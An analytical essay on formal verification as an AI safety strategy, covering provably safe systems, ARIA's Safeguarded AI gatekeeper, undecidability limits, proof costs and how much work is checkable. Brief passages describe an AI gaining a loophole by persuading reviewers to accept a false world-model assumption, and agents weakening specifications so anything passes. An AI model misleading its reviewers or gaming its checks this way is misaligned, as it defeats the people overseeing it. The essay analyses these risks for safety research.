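An older idea is proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in 1998. A program comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules, and your computer checks the proof first and refuses to run the program if the proof fails. Normally, when you download a program written by a stranger, you have to trust the stranger or run the program where it can do little damage. The early rules were modest, for example that a program must never use one kind of data as if it were another.

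*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes extending this from programs to machines, and eventually to most dangerous equipment. Both authors later helped write the guaranteed safe AI paper. Under their plan, AI would discover useful knowledge and algorithms and turn them into proof-carrying code. A worldwide standard would then require powerful hardware to run only proof-carrying code. People would control the specifications, with AI's help. AI could write the code and the proof, but not the proof checker.

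Secure hardware devices called "provable contracts" would enforce the rules by checking each action against a formal specification before it happens. A graphics chip, the kind of processor that runs most AI, would refuse any program without a valid proof. Other contracts would govern changes to the rules, for example by requiring a vote.

The formal-methods proposals would require a proof of safety at each step of a dangerous process. One example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and releases it from drones. The design software and the synthesis machine would not produce a virus without a proof that it was safe, and the drones would not take off without a proof of safety. The group would have to defeat every check, but each check would need a specification of "safe for humans" that nobody has yet written.

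Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the AI systems people deploy will mostly not be neural networks, because those are too messy to prove things about. A neural network would learn a task, and people would deploy ordinary software that does the same thing. Either the network would write that software, or a second AI would derive it by examining the network's internal workings. Tegmark and Omohundro admit that the first method might need an AI of roughly human ability, by which point some researchers think it would already be too late.

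Dalrymple and colleagues are more permissive. Their definition allows neural networks that control equipment, world models that AI has learned from data, and probabilistic guarantees. It also doesn't specify who must adopt the system. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that extend to the physics of the hardware, and they want them used everywhere, since a safe machine in one country doesn't stop someone from running dangerous code in another.

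Tegmark and Omohundro include physics because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the chips they run on. They therefore propose devices that detect tampering and erase their secret keys when it happens. They don't have a complete design for such hardware. Their paper is a manifesto with a list of research problems, and they say that some of the components don't yet exist.

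"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) calls its approach the only one that guarantees control. It argues that a computer has a finite number of possible states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate that property, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This is a good reason to want a proof. But people would usually know only that they hadn't found a proof, not that none exists, and a system can be safe for years while its proof is undiscovered or too long to write down.

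This plan replaces trust in AI developers and users with trust in the specifications, the proof checker, the physical model of the hardware and the factories that build it. People would also have to trust whoever sets the worldwide standard, who would hold a great deal of power. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker of about 300 lines, but the hardware supply chain is necessarily large.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

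The best-documented attempt to build such a system is the Safeguarded AI programme, which the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, launched in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page puts the budget at £59 million. The programme originally aimed to provide the kind of numerical safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

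The central idea was a gatekeeper, an AI system that would work out the consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits. AI systems of roughly human ability would help experts write the world model and the specification, and people would review every change, as programmers review each other's code. Another AI, possibly far more capable, would learn to do the task in a way that made proof easier. A separate AI would search for the proof, and a formally verified checker would decide whether to accept it.

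Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each intended to refute a common objection:

- **Scaffolding** would show that people can specify safety in the real world, by building a shared language for world models, specifications and proofs.
- **Machine learning** would show that an AI trained to meet such a specification can compete with one that isn't.
- **Applications** would show that organisations would really use it.

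The proposed test applications included balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials and directing mobile phone signals. Dalrymple wanted problems that scientists already understood, that were predictable in principle and that were difficult mainly because they had many interacting parts. These were sensible choices for a first demonstration, but success would have been little evidence that the approach could handle tasks such as advising a government in a crisis.

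He also had a political aim. He hoped that if the gatekeeper worked, experts around the world would agree that people should use frontier AI (the most capable models) only through systems with numerical guarantees. Such a rule would be very close to a restriction to checkable work. Using a simplified game-theory model, he estimated that rivals could agree to the rule if it made unrestricted AI safe to release within 15 years and meanwhile delivered more than 5% of that AI's potential value.

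ARIA then gave up most of this plan. Shortly before applications closed, it stopped the machine-learning area, which would have given £18 million to a single non-profit organisation, and moved the money into the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview, Dalrymple explained that ordinary AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities he wanted to pay for would arrive without ARIA's help. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the applicants.

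ARIA later also cancelled the second phase of the physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. It had wanted to demonstrate a safer way to offer AI to the public than a general-purpose chat service. In its view, the hope that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available had now been disproved. Dalrymple became technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director.

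In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann gives a second reason for the change. She thinks an international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely, at least in time to matter. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by making formal verification cheaper and faster. It has two technical areas, tooling and applications, and is due to end in late 2027. The tools are meant to let large numbers of AI agents write and check proofs in parallel, for systems far larger than human teams have verified.

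None of these reasons involved a failure of the mathematics. ARIA stopped before anyone had built a full gatekeeper and tested it on a power grid, so the programme hasn't shown whether the original idea works. But it shows how quickly a plan that depends on restricting AI can lose its purpose if others don't adopt it.

ARIA's programme page describes only one result in any detail, from a team led by the start-up HASH that is working on the supply of medicines. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its supply chains and identified promising uses. This is useful preparation, but it is not a deployed AI with a proven limit on the harm it can do.

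The cybersecurity work should be easier to judge. It has a precedent in HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a manned helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. In November 2025 Dalrymple favoured a formally verified firewall as the first demonstration. It would protect infrastructure such as power grids and air traffic control, which increasingly relies on the open internet. A call for proposals, open since 4 September 2026 and listed on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, offers funding to teams that build security software with machine-checked proofs. They will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack each finished system.

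Ammann writes that as AI takes over finding proofs, people will have to trust only the specifications and the assumptions around them. She wants tools that point out hidden assumptions and awkward cases to reviewers. She also notes that the proof must be about the system actually in use. A supplier could send a valid proof for version 3 of a firewall and deliver version 4.

AI will also help to write the specifications and the world models, so the programme's safety still depends partly on the AI's motives. An AI that wanted a loophole could get one without faking a proof, by persuading a reviewer that storms never add more than 0.5 metres. Ammann accepts that how much the programme can get from AI depends on how aligned and reliable the AI is, and she lists this among its open questions.

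## How far can proof reach, and what does it cost?

A water tank is an easy subject for a proof because one short formula describes it. Critics of the formal-methods proposals doubt that anyone can describe a virus or a city street nearly as well. They also ask who will write the specifications, and whether there are programs that no checker can verify. And for decades proof was so expensive that few projects used it, even where it worked.

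### Can anyone model the messy parts of the world?

Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that a proof is about symbols, so a proof about the physical world is at best about a rough approximation of it.

One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a tool called PropCheck to verify that bugs in the lander's own code would not make it fail. The verification did not cover the descent itself or a faulty transistor in the lander's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and he cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the chance of failure only from 50% to about 40%.

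Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict what a new virus would do to people is to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a whole body would also require a detailed description of that body at the start. When Google scientists mapped a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain in the same detail would fill about 1.4 million petabytes.

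He thinks it would be harder still to prove that a chatbot's answer won't mislead anyone. The model used in the proof would have to cover everyone who might read the answer, and even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context.

In the discussion below Dickson's post, Omohundro agreed with most of the specific points but wanted to prove simpler things. He accepted that nobody can yet tell automatically whether a DNA sequence is harmful, but argued that engineers could build a synthesiser that provably refuses any sequence that a governing body hasn't approved with a digital signature. The proof would then be about access control, which engineers understand much better than diseases.

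This is a good answer for biosecurity because it could stop someone from making smallpox at home, but it helps less with the checkable-work rule. If an AI designed a new vaccine sequence, the people deciding whether to sign it would still need trials or expert judgement to find out whether it was safe.

Another reader complained that Dickson had attacked a more ambitious plan than the one proposed, since Tegmark and Omohundro describe machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. The complaint is fair for a machine that only checks a list, but Dickson's objection applies in full to the machine Dalrymple and colleagues hope for, which would refuse anything harmful.

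Omohundro also argued that you can prove something about a system without simulating it. If you pull a weight on a frictionless spring 10 centimetres from its resting point and let go, its total energy stays constant, so it will never move further than 10 centimetres from that point. You can know this without calculating where the weight will be at any moment. The tank proof worked in the same way. A reader replied that such neat laws seem very unlikely for brains or large neural networks. Omohundro conceded that intelligent systems are hard to predict in detail, but he proposed to prove only that they stay within limits.

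His other example was bridges. There are about five million, they rarely fall down, and engineers build them by following rules based on measurement and physics. If someone wrote those rules in Lean, an AI that designed a bridge could attach a proof that the design follows them all, and anyone could check the proof.

A reader replied that the rules for building bridges work because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could probably obey every rule and still build in a fault. Omohundro agreed that today's engineering practice wouldn't withstand a powerful adversary. He wants proofs that cover everything an attacker of a specified kind could do, so somebody has to specify the kinds of attacker.

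Dickson also predicted that AI would help with finding proofs but not with modelling the world, at least until it was far more capable than human experts, by which time it would be too late. The part about proofs has held up very well. As for modelling, most of the impressive results of 2026 concern mathematics and software, so they are little evidence that AI can model a human body.

### Who writes the specification?

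Even a program that sorts a list is easy to specify wrongly, and most software does something much vaguer than sorting. In *Cyber Defence*, an article on companies that verify software, Metz points out that mathematics has had settled rules for centuries, whereas someone must write down how an application should behave before anyone can verify it. Designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people start using the application.

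Old software is particularly hard to replace with verified code. *Funding formal methods for the cyberpocalypse* calls it foolish to pay for wholesale verified replacements of popular open-source programs, because some of their requirements are recorded only informally, in old email chains. A replacement could meet its written specification and still break a bank's payroll that relied on undocumented behavior in the original.

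It is even harder to specify that a program does no harm elsewhere. Another reader of Dickson's post gave the example of a program that sends a series of innocent-looking requests to somebody else's database and triggers an unknown bug. To rule this out, the proof would have to describe every system the program might contact. Omohundro's approach is to verify the database instead, so that no series of requests can break it. This protects only the systems whose owners take part.

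AI can write specifications too. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that study a program, decide what to prove about it and then prove it, with almost no human involvement. On three real codebases, the agents produced over 1,200 machine-checked theorems, and they found bugs in a drone's autopilot. Finding bugs is useful whoever chose the theorems. But the number of theorems is a poor guide to how safe the software is, because an AI could prove hundreds of trivial facts about a program and miss the property that matters for safety. According to Inc. Russia, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that AI-written specifications may give developers a false sense of security.

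One way to test a specification is to break the program on purpose. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this in a project to verify the encryption behind the messaging app Signal. The researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. If the specification had been too loose to exclude those bugs, the faulty versions could have passed. The system proved that both were insecure. The test covered only two bugs, both already known, but other teams could try hundreds.

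### Programs that no checker can judge

In the early 1950s, the mathematician Henry Rice published a theorem about properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

No checker can always tell whether a program will delete your files. If one existed, you could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, deletes the files if the verdict is "safe", and does nothing if the verdict is "dangerous". Either way, the checker would be wrong about that program.

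Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies this kind of reasoning to a gatekeeper that reads an AI's programs before they run. The programs can run for ever, and the gatekeeper must back each verdict with a certificate that a machine can check in finite time. He studies three rules:

- **The program never performs a forbidden action, such as opening a safe.** The gatekeeper can confirm every violation by running the program until it happens. But no rulebook can certify every program that obeys.
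- **The program's published output never depends on a secret.** No rulebook can certify every program that obeys, and none can identify every program that leaks.
- **The program eventually answers every request.** Again, no rulebook can cover all the programs that obey or all those that don't.

His example is a program that tests the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, so the program is safe only if the conjecture is true. Nobody has proved it, so nobody can currently certify the program, even though it is short and easy to read.

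Pérez-Acle also proves that any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program fails to approve some safe program about as long as the rulebook. That program searches for its own certificate and opens the safe if it finds one. A correct rulebook can't certify it, because it would then open the safe, so it never does.

A time limit makes checking easier. If programs may run for only an hour, the gatekeeper can run each one in isolation for an hour and see what happens. But a checker that is always right can't be much faster than this on every program, because a program could run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what it predicts before the hour is up.

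Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a broader limit, that no fixed verifier can certify every policy-compliant instance above a given complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so a long string of random digits has high complexity. Hasan bases his claim on a proof that for any fixed formal system and any large enough *n*, the system can't prove the combined statement "this instance obeys the policy and has complexity above *n*".

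The conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the policy is that a car's chosen speed must be below 50 kilometres an hour. A record of the car's camera images and chosen speed can be arbitrarily complex, and a checker can still approve it by reading one number. Nobody can prove that the record is that complex, but the checker doesn't need to. Hasan recommends attaching a proof to each instance, which is sensible, but his definition of a verifier already allows attached proofs, so this would not avoid the limit if the limit were real.

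Pérez-Acle's theorems hold, but they do little to undermine the checkable-work rule, because the rule can tolerate a checker that rejects some good work. He makes a similar point himself, that a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list containing every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. One of his examples is eBPF, a system that lets people add small programs to the core of an operating system. Its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some that are harmless.

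How much a cautious checker rejects depends on the rule and on how sophisticated the checker is. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. For 98.2% of them, methods that never wrongly approved a program could certify whether the program takes the forbidden action. For the secrecy rule, the same methods settled only 42.6% of the programs whose true status he could establish. A cruder test, which admits a program only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it, admitted 71.9% of the safe programs in another set of very small models and 47.3% when the models were slightly larger. These are toy programs, so the percentages are not forecasts for real software.

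A programmer whose program is rejected can also change it. The Goldbach program, for example, becomes easy to check if it is changed to stop after a million numbers. Omohundro makes the same point in reply to people who raise undecidability, arguing that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary software because they can design their own so that a proof is possible.

### What a proof used to cost

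seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program may do. It has about 8,700 lines of code in the language C. The proof that this code meets its specification, which its developers completed in 2009, ran to about 200,000 lines and took roughly 20 person-years, including the time they spent building tools. That is about 23 lines of proof for each line of code, and something like four hours of skilled work. At that price, verification made sense for a kernel in a military helicopter but not for a hotel's booking system.

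CompCert, a verified compiler that translates C into processor instructions, took six years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*.

Proofs also take work to maintain. Ochem (2026), in *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, describes code that he had proved correct seven years earlier. The code was unchanged and still correct, but the newest version of the proving software could no longer complete the proof. He estimated that the repair would take him several days, never found the time, and eventually gave the job to an AI agent. Ochem works for AdaCore, which sells verification tools, so he has a commercial reason to like the result, but little commercial reason to report that proofs stop working.

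AI systems began writing whole proofs about software a few years ago. Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs* (2024) reported that Baldur, from a team led by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, proved nearly 66% of its test theorems when combined with an older tool.

### What AI-written proofs cost now

*Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) gives the clearest cost estimate. The researchers used AI agents to verify encryption code in the programming language Rust. The agents proved about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines, at an estimated cost of a few dollars per line of code, with wide variation. If a verification expert costs $100 an hour, seL4's four hours per line come to $400, so the price may have fallen a hundredfold. The comparison is loose because encryption functions have exact mathematical definitions,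 which an operating system lacks, and because the few dollars seem to cover the AI's fees but not the researchers' time.

DeepMind's Signal project was much larger. Its agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol and another 5.3 million to show that every instruction in the compiled program behaves as it should. Checking the compiled program matters because it is what the phone runs, and compiling can introduce errors that weren't in the programmers' code. Human experts reviewed every specification, and the agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to examine. The work took four weeks.

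The DeepMind team verified Signal's encryption but not the whole app, so a fault in how the app displays messages could still expose them. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that DeepMind hasn't disclosed the cost and that earlier verification work by the Signal Foundation made the job faster. Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, said the method was still a long way from covering all the world's software, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*.

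Smaller teams report similar savings. Inc. Russia describes a tool by Chuyue Sun and her colleagues that repeated a Signal verification project in half a day for under $500. The original took three specialists five months. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents ported the CompCert compiler to Lean in six weeks. Both projects repeated earlier work, which is easier than finding a proof for the first time because a proof is known to exist and the AI may be able to read it.

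AI already produces very large amounts of mathematics. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the start-up Axiom used agents to translate the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages on algebra and geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model (Mehta counts 719). Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results it had not formalised could contain errors.

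That warning illustrates the checkable-work rule well. If a manuscript comes with a Lean proof, a mathematician has to confirm only that the formal statement matches the claim in the text. Without one, somebody has to read the argument, and few people are qualified to do so. A strict version of the rule would accept manuscripts with Lean proofs at once and hold back the others, even though the same AI produced both and most of those held back may well be right.

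Investors are betting that the method will carry over to ordinary software. Metz lists the start-ups &Truth, Axiom and Logical Intelligence, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, among the companies hoping to verify software in Lean. In March 2026, Axiom reported high scores on a standard test of code verification, according to The Indian Express' *AI writes buggy code. A Silicon Valley startup wants to fix it* (2026).

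A high score on a test of this kind is evidence of skill at proving, but not at deciding what to prove, because the test usually supplies the specification. *Maestro* (2026) describes a system of cooperating AI agents in which one agent writes a program but may not alter the specification or the theorem. This prevents the easiest cheat, which is to weaken the specification until anything passes. The agent's code also may not contain the placeholder that Lean accepts in place of a missing proof.

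Proof also faces technical obstacles. The usual way to verify code is to give the code and its specification to a program that generates a list of statements to prove. In slides from June 2026, Lean's developers acknowledged that this step had not yet scaled up inside proof assistants.

A proof does seem to protect the code it covers. In 105 million test runs, lean-zip showed only two faults, both outside the verified code (Bowne and Spindler, 2026). But Inc. Russia reports that Will Wilson's testing company, Antithesis, spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found further faults with its own tests. Wilson says a proof can't protect against broken hardware or careless users. He sells testing, but Dickson made the same point about Mars.

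### Where proof is available

The table sorts kinds of work by how close they are to a useful proof. "No credible route" is a judgement about present science, and advances in biology could change it. Even for work with this label, a proof can usually cover some small part of the task.

| Status | Work | What a proof can cover | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available now | Mathematics written in Lean | The theorem follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement is the one people meant |
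| Available now | Encryption code | The compiled code gives the specified protection | The rest of the app, the phone and its user |
| Available now | Small operating-system kernels and compilers | The program meets its specification | Hardware faults |
| Available now | Individual circuits in a chip | The circuit's logic is right, for example in division | Electrical noise, manufacturing defects and most of the chip's other parts |
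| Plausible soon | Firewalls, medical-device firmware and power-grid software | The program obeys its written safety rules | The equipment it controls, and any rule that nobody wrote |
| Plausible soon | Calculating taxes or welfare benefits | The amount follows from the law as someone has formalised it | Ambiguous laws and wrong personal data |
| Plausible soon | Machines with simple, well-measured physics | The machine stays within limits if conditions do | Conditions outside the world model |
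| Plausible soon | A DNA synthesiser locked to signed sequences | The machine makes nothing unsigned | Whether a signed sequence is harmless |
| No credible route | Showing that a new DNA sequence is harmless | The sequence is not on a list of known pathogens | What it does in a body |
| No credible route | A car that never crashes in city traffic | The planned path is safe in the car's own model | What pedestrians do and what the sensors miss |
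| No credible route | A program that harms no other system on the internet | The program never uses the network | Everything it does if it has to use the network |
| No credible route | Advice on strategy or public policy | The arithmetic is right | Whether the advice is good |

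## How much economically valuable work can be checked?

Only a small part of the work people do for a living can be proved correct, so most work would have to pass a weaker check, such as a test, a measurement or an expert's reading. Nobody has directly measured how much work could pass one. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) comes closest, with an index that rates the tasks of every US occupation for how easily an AI could learn them by reinforcement learning. That kind of training needs a way to score attempts, so the tasks that suit it often have results someone can check. But the index wasn't designed to measure checkability, and a task's rating sometimes doesn't match how easily its results can be checked.

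### What AI can practise

Karpathy compares AI with the computers of the 1980s. He writes that the best way to predict which jobs those computers would take over was to ask whether somebody could write down the rules for doing them, as with typing or bookkeeping. For AI, he thinks the best question is whether somebody can verify the result, because an AI can practise tasks with verifiable results. An AI may still learn other tasks by imitating people or carrying over skills from its training, but he considers these routes less dependable. He offers this idea to explain AI's uneven progress and doesn't test it on data.

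In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu drew a similar line between tasks that are easy and hard for AI to learn. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), he argued that hard tasks depend on many details of the context and have no objective measure of success to learn from. Unlocking a customer's account is easy because the customer either can or can't log in afterwards, while advising them on whether to change career is hard. Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. Allowing for the hard tasks brought this below 0.53%, a cut of about a fifth. The estimate predates reinforcement learning becoming the main way to improve leading AI models, so his distinction is more useful today than the estimate itself.

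### The task index

Tomei and Klein Teeselink started with O\*NET, a US database that lists 17,951 tasks in 894 occupations. They had an AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rate each task in the context of the job. The context matters because a statistical assistant who "prepares reports" formats tables, while a chief sustainability officer weighs evidence and other people's views.

The model first decided whether the task needs a body. If it does, the task scores zero, because the index covers only training that takes place in software. The model then gave every other task a score from 1 to 10 on eight criteria:

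| Criterion | What a score of 10 means | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can settle whether the result is right | 5.2 |
| Simulation | The setting is already digital and costs almost nothing to copy | 5.6 |
| Information | Everything relevant is available in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variety | Every instance of the task has the same structure | 4.4 |
| Length | A single step completes the task | 5.4 |
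| Feedback | The AI gets an immediate and specific signal at each step | 5.9 |
| Tools | The AI can work through text, code or direct links to other software | 6.6 |
| Output | The task leaves a product that someone can grade by itself | 6.6 |

If *S* is the average of a task's eight scores, its index is

(*S* − 1) ÷ 9 × 100.

A task rated 1 on everything gets 0, one rated 10 on everything gets 100, and one that averages 5.5 gets 50. An occupation's index is the average over its tasks, weighted by O\*NET's importance ratings. For example, if a job has a digital task that scores 60 and a physical task that scores 0, and the digital task is twice as important, the job scores 40.

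About 44% of the tasks require a physical body and score zero. The rest average 52, and the average occupation scores 29. Data entry keyers (76), proofreaders (76) and payroll clerks (75) score highest, with travel agents and tax preparers a little lower. Forty-seven occupations score zero, including dishwashers, stonemasons and housekeepers. Among broad groups, computing and mathematical jobs have the highest average (56) and construction has the lowest (8).

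Well-paid work can also score highly. When Tomei and Klein Teeselink matched the index to about 94 million job records, the average score rose from 34 in the lowest-paid tenth of jobs to 43 in the eighth tenth, then fell to 39 in the highest-paid tenth. Executives scored lowest of any seniority level, at 34.

The ranking of occupations depends little on which AI model rates them, though the scores themselves vary more. The researchers repeated the ratings with two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3, and the occupation scores from any two models had a correlation of about 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. For single tasks, the correlation was between 0.87 and 0.90. GLM-5.3 gave higher scores, with an average of 33 per occupation.

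Agreement between the three models doesn't show that they are right, because they all followed the same instructions and may share the same misjudgements. Tomei and Klein Teeselink also compared their index with an earlier study's human ratings of which tasks language models could speed up. The two matched well across all occupations, but mostly because physical work scored low on both. Among tasks that don't need a body, the correlation was about −0.1. The human raters were answering a different question, so this isn't evidence of a mistake, but no human ratings yet support the index for the work where it matters most. Nobody has yet compared the index with the automation that actually follows, a comparison that Tomei and Klein Teeselink name as a next step.

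### A reward good enough for training

Training an AI requires a much less accurate check than relying on its answers does. Suppose an automatic grader passes 70% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. One version of an AI answers correctly 60% of the time, and another 50%. The grader passes 54% of the better version's answers (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30%) and 50% of the other's. Over 10,000 attempts each, that is about 5,400 passes against 5,000, which is far too big a difference to be luck, so developers can use the grader to choose which version to keep. But 12 of every 54 answers it passes from the better version are wrong, and that 22% error rate would be unacceptable for work such as fitting a car's brakes.

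Training can also take place where failure does no harm. An AI learning to run a nuclear power station could cause a thousand meltdowns in a simulator and improve after each one, so the index puts nuclear reactor operators and air traffic controllers above the median occupation. But at a real reactor, somebody has to know that an action is safe before anyone takes it, and good average performance in a simulator doesn't show that a particular action is safe.

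Sometimes the reward is exact but measures the wrong thing. Karpathy's examples of verifiable goals include the time people spend watching videos. A computer can count that to the second, and an AI can learn to increase it, but the count doesn't show whether viewers are glad they watched.

Conversely, some work would be allowed under the checkable-work rule even though it is poor material for training. A five-year clinical trial, for example, may be a good enough reason to trust a drug, but it is nearly useless for training because reinforcement learning needs a great many attempts.

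The index is a loose guide to what the rule would permit. Verification is only one of eight equally weighted criteria, so a task that scored 1 for verification and 8 for everything else would get an index of 68, well above the average for computing jobs. Such cases are probably rare, since the criteria tend to rise and fall together. But mental health counsellors and marriage therapists score a few points above the median occupation, even though Tomei and Klein Teeselink use the outcome of psychotherapy as their example of something professionals dispute. The scoring instructions also give credit to tasks that an AI judge could mark against a rubric, which may be fine for training but doesn't establish that the judge can be trusted.

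Physical work can score low on the index even when its results are easy to check. Dishwashers score zero because software can't wash a plate, but anyone can see whether a plate is clean. If capable robots became common, much of the lowest-scoring work would be easy to check.

About 56% of the tasks don't need a body. Half of those score 5 or less for verification and at least a quarter score 7 or more, so between 14% and 28% of all tasks need no body and score at least 7. If checks become dependable at a score of about 7, the rule would permit that share of today's tasks, judging by verification scores alone. This estimate is rough because the cut-off is arbitrary, an AI gave the scores, and the calculation counts entries in a database instead of hours or money.

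Some of the work left out is very well paid. When physical tasks are excluded, the jobs that language models can speed up but that are hard to train them to do are mostly in research, engineering and writing, and include physicists, biochemists and editors. When all tasks are included, jobs with high exposure to language models and a low index make up 5.4% of positions and pay $122,970 on average, compared with $93,783 for all jobs. Chief executives hold nearly half of those positions, which explains much of the difference.

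### Cheap to produce, expensive to check

Even a reliable check may cost too much to be worth running. Catalini and colleagues built an economic model of this problem with separate costs for automating a task and verifying the result.

In the simplest version of the model, the cost of automating a task is *i* ÷ *K*, where *i* is how hard the task is to automate and *K* combines the computing power and knowledge available to AI. As *K* grows, every task becomes cheaper to automate.

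The cost of verifying work is *w* × *t* ÷ *S*, where *w* is an expert's wage, *S* is the expert's accumulated experience, and *t* is how long it takes for the quality of the work to become clear. *t* can be milliseconds for a program that won't compile, or years for an investment in a new company. In the model, a long wait is expensive even if nobody is checking, because someone remains liable for any error that hasn't been found yet.

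Suppose *w* is $100 an hour and *S* is 10. Work whose quality becomes clear after an hour then costs $100 × 1 ÷ 10 = $10 to verify, and work whose quality becomes clear after 1,000 hours costs $10,000. A company that will spend at most $500 on verification would pay for the first check but not the second.

Comparing the cost of automating with the wage, and the cost of verifying with the budget, sorts tasks into four zones. The examples here are only illustrations:

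| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: a small program with good tests | Runaway risk zone: a ten-year business strategy |
| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: mending a burst pipe | Pure tacit zone: settling an old feud between two colleagues |

The checkable-work rule would keep AI in the safe industrial zone. In the model, competition also pushes firms into the runaway risk zone, because a firm that skips verification saves the wages of the people who would do the checking, while others bear part of the damage.

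Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. This measure can be misleading because it can be zero even when AI could do work that nobody can afford to check. For example, if 60% of tasks are cheap to automate and 60% are affordable to verify, the gap is zero. But if only 30% of tasks are both, another 30% could be automated without anyone being able to afford to check them. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and identify the unverified work as the source of the danger.

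The model predicts that the gap will widen, because computing power grows while experience may shrink. People learn to judge work by doing it. In the simplified version, experience settles at the time spent on routine work plus the time spent on deliberate practice, divided by the rate at which skill fades. If a person spends 0.4 of their time on routine work and 0.1 on practice, and the rate is 0.05, experience settles at 10. If AI takes over three-quarters of the routine work, experience falls to (0.1 + 0.1) ÷ 0.05 = 4, and each check costs two and a half times as much. More practice, for instance on simulated cases, can make up the loss. Raising practice time to 0.4 brings experience back to 10.

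The paper is theoretical. Its diagrams use illustrative values, and it doesn't estimate the cost of verifying the work in any real job. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That fits the argument about lost experience, but it doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking.

The prediction is also weaker for the strongest kinds of check. In the model, a check that is fully measurable, such as a fixed test a program has to pass, counts as part of doing the work, and AI can take it over. Verification means only what is left for people to judge. The paper warns that using one AI to check another gives false confidence, because similar systems miss similar errors. This is a good reason to distrust an AI reviewer's opinion, but it applies much less to a proof assistant, which was not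 trained on the same data.

### When to hand a task over

A buyer can put these costs into one rule. Let *G* be the cost of generating a result, *C* the cost of checking it, *p* the chance that the result is bad and the checker accepts it, *L* the loss if that happens, and *H* the cost of having a person do the work. Handing the task to an AI pays if

*G* + *C* + *p* × *L* < *H*.

As an invented example, suppose an AI writes a small software function that comes with good tests. The AI charges $5, and checking its work costs $40. The chance of accepting a bad version is 0.1%, and a bad version would do $10,000 of damage, so the expected damage is $10. The total is $55, compared with $400 for a programmer.

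For a strategy memo, the AI still costs 5, but an expert's time to check the argument costs 3,000. The company has a 2% chance of accepting a bad memo, and acting on one would lose it 100,000, so the expected loss is 2,000. The total is 5,005, while a consultant costs 4,000, so the company should hire the consultant.

The AI's fee hardly matters in either case. The memo would be worth delegating if the checker could reduce the chance of a false acceptance to below about 1%, or if checking cost less than 1,995.

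Consultants make mistakes too, and a fair comparison has to include them. If the consultant's memo has a 3% chance of losing the same 100,000, the expected cost of the human option is 4,000 + 3,000 = 7,000, and the AI is cheaper after all. The checkable-work rule would still bar the AI from writing the memo, because the rule requires checking to cost much less than doing the work, and here it costs three-quarters as much.

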